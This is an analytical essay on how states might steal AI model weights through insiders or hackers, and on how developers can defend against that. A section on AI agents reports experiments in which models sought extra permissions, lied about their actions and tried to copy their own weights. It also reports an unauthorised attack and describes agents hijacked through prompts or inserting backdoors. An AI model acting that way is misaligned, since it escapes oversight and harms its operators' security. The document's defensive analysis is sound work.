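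The predicted date of the theft has not yet arrived, and even in the summer of 2027, a lack of news would be weak evidence that no theft had happened. Ten people in a poll that Dean used gave only a 47% chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month, and the government might not tell the public if it did.

Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, had thought *AI 2027* far-fetched, but a year later the firm found that many of the scenario's specific predictions were close to reality. Several *AI 2027* authors lengthened their own timelines during 2025, then shortened them in early 2026. These judgements are about the speed of AI progress and do not show that the scenario is right about theft.

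The polls behind the security forecast are also small. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants at a security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's leading model before 2030. In a later poll, ten people gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, even if it tried to screen them out. People who attend workshops on AI security may worry about it more than other experts do.

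### AI agents with staff permissions

Companies increasingly let AI agents do work that needs an employee's permissions, such as reading internal documents, changing code and running programs on company servers. These agents can do much of what an insider can, but they are software, so hackers can attack them.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat such agents as possible insiders because an AI agent, like an employee, has authorised access and may do harm with it, on purpose or by mistake. They note that agents built by US military staff on the platform GenAI.mil may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. But most official insider-threat programmes cover only people.

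Pistillo and colleagues worry most about an agent that acts against its owner's wishes without any outside influence. In experiments, AI models have secretly tried to gain extra permissions, lied about what they had done and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it may not occur in normal use. But the risk is not purely hypothetical, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without permission in July 2026. Still, Dean put the chance of the best American model escaping with its own weights at under 1% in December 2026, and an escape would help a foreign state only if that state obtained the copy.

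A state has more to gain from taking over an agent that someone else runs. RAND includes this in its list of attack vectors, under prompts that make a model run code its owner did not intend. Its examples involve simple applications, such as a mathematics tool built on GPT-3 that an attacker got to access private settings. An agent with an engineer's permissions would be a far more valuable target.

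Hijacking an agent blurs the line between remote intrusion and inside help, on which the fourth premise depends. If it counts as remote intrusion, because no person helped, then hackers can get the benefits of an insider without recruiting one, and r rises. If it counts as inside help, then a partly measures hacking skill. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of recruiting a useful employee and a 30% chance of taking over a useful agent. Its chance of getting at least one of them is 65%. If AI doubles the chance of taking over an agent to 60%, the chance of getting at least one rises to 80%.

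AI agents differ from employees in ways that help both defenders and attackers. Nobody can bribe an agent or threaten its family, and it cannot carry a drive out of the building. A company can also record everything an agent does and cut off its access in a second. But unlike employees, copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

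Dean expected that AI would eventually write most of the code that protects the data centre, and that a model working inside it would be well placed to notice mistakes or insert a backdoor. A state that could influence such a model would have something like an insider on the security team, though there is no public evidence that any state has tried this.

### Insiders who can take everything

A sceptic could reasonably reply that the state should find a better insider. Someone who can read the whole file, copy it to a drive and leave with it needs almost no help from hackers, so t in the formula is close to 1 even before AI improves it. If a is 0.8, r is 0.2 and AI raises t from 0.9 to 0.95, P rises only from 0.78 to 0.81.

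The answer holds at a company where one person can copy the weights without anyone else's approval and nobody checks large transfers or what people carry out. In Nevo's example for Rodriguez and Harris, which gave almost a two-thirds chance of a leak, all 50 employees were assumed to have full permission to read the weights. The people who leaked Meta's and Mistral's models already had complete copies, so they didn't need hackers.

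Quite recently, a state may have needed little more than one willing employee to steal the weights from a leading company. That would have been true if about 1,000 people really did work with the weights at one company in December 2024 and many of them could copy the files. The leading companies' security has reportedly come close to level three since then, which should make copying harder, but they do not say how many people can still copy the weights.

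Restricting access also makes the ideal insider harder to find. In the example with 30 such people, a state that relied on them would usually fail, however little technical help they needed. The sceptic can claim both that recruitment nearly always works and that the recruit needs no hackers only by assuming that a great many people at the company can each steal the model alone.

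## What the argument means for defence

Whether the sceptic is right affects how a company should divide a limited security budget between stopping hackers and stopping people who have access. The table compares three ways of spending the same money, using invented numbers throughout. It uses the formula for separate routes, in which the company keeps its weights only if remote intrusion (chance of success r) and all other routes (combined chance of success h) fail.

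| | Chance of keeping the weights now | After halving r | After halving h | After cutting both by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic right (r = 0.2, h = 0.9) | 8% | 9% | 44% | 32% |
| Sceptic wrong (r = 0.6, h = 0.2) | 32% | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| Sceptic partly right (r = 0.5, h = 0.5) | 25% | 38% | 38% | 42% |

If the sceptic is right, better network defences achieve almost nothing until the company deals with insiders and physical access. If the sceptic is wrong, the company should spend on network defences first. Measures that work against both routes are never the worst option, and they are the best one when the sceptic is partly right. Nobody knows r or h for a real company, so these measures are the safest choice. That conclusion assumes that cutting both chances by 30% costs about as much as halving one of them, which nobody has measured.

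Waiting to find out who is right would be a mistake, because some defences are slow to build. A company can fix a software flaw in days, but secure buildings, staff security programmes and checks on suppliers can take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need strong protection to start planning these measures now.

RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If h were 0.9, a company that made remote intrusion impossible would still lose its weights nine times in ten. A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server creates the same problem, since a thief can take that copy and ignore the rest. Combined operations are a partial exception, because stopping either half prevents the theft, but a company cannot count on the thief choosing one.

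### Measures sorted by route

RAND's benchmarks list dozens of measures, and each security level includes everything in the levels below it. The table sorts some of the main measures by the route they block, which RAND does not do.

| Measure | Mainly blocks | First appears at |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt software updates | Remote intrusion | SL1 |
| A team that can find zero-days | Remote intrusion | SL4 |
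| Confidential computing | Remote intrusion | SL4 |
| Insider threat programme | People | SL3 |
| Occasional tests of employees' integrity | People | SL4 |
| Guarded data centres | Close access | SL2 |
| Routine sweeps for hidden devices | Close access | SL3 |
| Fewer people with access to the weights | Both | SL3 |
| Approval by several people | Both | SL3 |
| Narrow interfaces to the weights | Both | SL3 |
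| Hardware limits on output | Both | SL4 |
| Isolated storage | Both | SL4 |

AI-automated hacking probably raises the standard most for software updates. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows seven days to install a security update on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. RAND set those deadlines in 2024, before AI models could take over a hardened network by themselves, and three weeks now looks like a long time to leave a known flaw unpatched.

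Confidential computing, which encrypts data in use, has been mainly a defence against hackers since the physical attacks of 2025, so it does not belong with the measures that block both routes. Before those attacks, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the best next step for protecting weights.

### How the measures that block both routes work

The simplest defence against both insiders and hackers is to cut the number of people who can copy the weights. Each person who loses access leaves recruiters with one fewer person to approach and hackers with one fewer useful account to steal. RAND points out that defences against insiders also hinder outsiders posing as employees.

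If several people must approve access to the weights, one recruit or one stolen login is not enough to get them. Anthropic published a plan for this in October 2024, which still appears on the page where it records changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, no engineer would have permanent access to the weights. Someone who needed them would give a reason, confirm the request on a physical security device, get another employee's approval, and then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. The arrangement works badly if colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit, or if a hacker takes over the system that records the approvals.

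A narrow interface lets staff use the weights without reading them. A researcher might send a question to a small program that runs beside the weights and returns only the model's answer. RAND recommends keeping that program simple and using as little outside code as possible, because extra code may contain flaws. This advice matters more as AI gets better at finding flaws, although the company can use AI to check its own program first.

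A separate hardware device can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. An intruder who controls those machines remotely can change their software settings but cannot rewire the device. At half a megabit per second, two terabytes would take about a year to send, whether a hacker or an employee started the transfer. The limit would not stop someone from pulling out a disk, so the company still needs encryption and guards.

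Isolated storage removes most or all of the connections that hackers could use, and strict rules on moving data also restrain insiders. A model that customers are using has to stay online, so RAND's benchmark exempts it from isolation even at SL5. Isolation therefore protects unreleased models and spare copies best.

Isolation also changes how the company should spend the rest of its money, because most of the remaining risk then comes from people and tampered equipment. The sceptic may be wrong at first about a company that starts with weak network defences, but right a few years later.

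RAND also asks for two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing, two layers would both fail 9% of the time, and four would all fail less than 1% of the time. But an administrator who controls several layers can switch them all off, so the layers are independent only if different people run them.

### Disputes among RAND's experts

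The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels. At the top, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most about measures that would make work slower or less pleasant.

One dispute was over whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND suggested a better interface as a compromise. If it lets researchers do nearly all their work without reading the weights, a company can revoke their permission to copy the weights without disrupting most of that work.

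The experts were just as divided over output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Both sides could have a point, depending on how many people use the model at once. A model that writes 50 words a second for each user sends each one about 2,400 bits a second, so a cap of half a megabit per second would allow about 200 users at once. That may suit a single group of machines. A service with a million users at once needs about 2.4 gigabits per second, which is enough to send two terabytes in under two hours.

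The company could cap the output of each group of machines separately, but a thief who controlled thousands of groups could take a small piece of the weights from each. Researchers also need to move whole models between data centres, which a strict cap would prevent. Output limits are therefore most promising for machines that only answer questions, and only if an intruder cannot easily spread between groups.

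### What developers had done by late 2026

AI companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. Anthropic hired 33 between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. A former Secret Service agent said demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience.

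The companies are also asking for more experience. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*, 2026). OpenAI's latest advert requires at least eight years and a US security clearance, and the job includes checking hardware, software and suppliers.

AI labs are also restricting access to their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off some areas, and has separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has also recruited from the CIA, much as Anthropic's internal-risk team has recruited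 from US intelligence. Since August 2025, OpenAI's head of corporate security has been an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years.

These barriers probably protect ideas better than weights. A closed building makes it harder to overhear researchers or read their whiteboards, but the weights are in data centres, often run by another firm. Turnstiles would also do little to stop an employee, and prosecutors allege that an employee planted the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

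Executives are especially hard to protect because they can overrule their security teams. 虎嗅网 reports that these teams usually have no veto, and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team that others in the company cannot force to compromise, and for checks on investors and others with influence.

Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their defences against hackers. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies have brought forward a change of encryption from several years away to 2027 and are restricting access to cryptographic research. New encryption mainly protects against remote attackers, and it doesn't prevent theft by an employee who is allowed to decrypt the data.

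### State spies in company safety policies

The leading developers publish policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks, including the theft of their models. Anthropic's policy has changed the most on insiders. Its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, never covered state programmes that specifically targeted the company. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened the standard's explicit exclusion of insiders from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

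Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard to a model for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that the company had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it. A kinder reading is that Anthropic was being honest about what its defences could stop. Either way, ASL-3 protection did not mean that a model was safe from a state using hackers or insiders.

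Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy in February. The old version committed the company to pausing if it could not implement the required protections in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic now considers some of those commitments sensible only if other companies match them, because it might fall behind if they don't.

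The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and separates the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by states | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections; research unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 for the most dangerous models |
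| Malicious insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour | Controls on everyone, including the chief executive, once AI can automate AI research |

Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations on its own, so no later version has committed the company to withstanding insiders who work for a state, although the new monitoring is aimed partly at insiders. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

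Even the industry-wide recommendation would not fully protect model weights, because SL4 is not meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. The sceptic's argument is strongest for those operations.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a similar gap. It recommended about SL4 security for models that could fully automate AI research, and said that one company's precautions are worth much less if its competitors do not take them.

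### What strong security costs

The most obvious drawback of stronger security is slower research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, told the *Financial Times* that the companies need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access. Mehta reports that she thinks these measures could slow the development of their models.

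Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what SL5 would cost. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security until 2022, guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought companies had enough reason of their own to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4. If only one company paid for SL5, it would fall behind its competitors.

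Protecting ideas may disrupt work more than protecting weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the strictest protection for research ideas could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A developer worried mainly about its weights can therefore avoid many of the most intrusive measures.

Surveillance of staff has drawbacks even when it works. Software that reads everyone's messages and records every file they open may drive away good researchers. The records would also be useful to a spy agency, because they show who has access to what and who is unhappy. A company that stores them carelessly could make its staff easier to recruit as spies.

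Monitoring will also lead to false accusations, because so few employees are spies. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, five of whom work for a foreign service. If its monitoring catches four of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, investigators will have about 30 innocent people to question along with the four spies.

Lie detectors do worse. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that some security advisers recommend them, along with checks on employees' finances and social lives. In 2003 a US National Research Council committee calculated that in a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 with ten spies, a polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Ana Montes passed a polygraph while she was spying for Cuba. US law also bars most private employers from giving staff polygraph tests.

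Choosing suspects by nationality would be worse still. Within a week of the arrest at OpenAI, Sexton (2026) asked about foreign staff in general in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 employees have family ties to China. Even if all five spies were among them, 995 of the 1,000 would be innocent. A recruiter could also respond by approaching someone without such ties.

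American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and AI companies would lose a lot of talent if they tried. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Suspicion can also backfire badly, as it did with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. The US government took away his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. In 1955 it let him leave for China, where he led the development of ballistic missiles.

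Some defences against recruitment place very little burden on staff. Two-person approval applies to everyone with access, so nobody is singled out as a suspect. Making it easy and safe to report a strange approach may help even more. In the earlier example of a spy agency that uses AI to screen a company's staff, if 5% of those who refused reported the approach, the agency had a 45% chance of finding a willing recruit before the first report. If 20% reported it, that chance would fall to 17%.

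Harsh security can undermine defence against insiders. An engineer whose parents have received threats may not report them if he expects to lose his job, and an employee who feels constantly under suspicion may develop the kind of grievance that intelligence recruiters look for.

### Where companies need the government

A company can meet most of SL3's requirements by itself. It does not need anyone's permission to fix software, remove access, require two approvals or search its meeting rooms.

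An AI company has limited ability to find out who is trying to recruit its staff. A background check can reveal debts or a false degree, but the company cannot see what an intelligence service knows about a foreign recruiter. Rosen argues that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist government expertise. Only the authorities can arrest a spy, and a company has little power to protect an employee's relatives abroad.

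RAND expects that fully reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. SL5 calls for hardware and software from extremely reliable sources. A government may know which suppliers a foreign state has compromised, and it already has experience protecting top-secret material.

Governments could also solve the problem of competition by requiring every leading developer to meet the same standard. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

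Government vetting is a less attractive form of help. The United States generally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so requiring one for everyone near the weights would exclude many of the industry's researchers. It would also offer limited protection, since Edward Snowden and Harold Martin both had clearances. The requirement would do the least harm at a company that had already limited the ability to copy the weights to a few dozen people.
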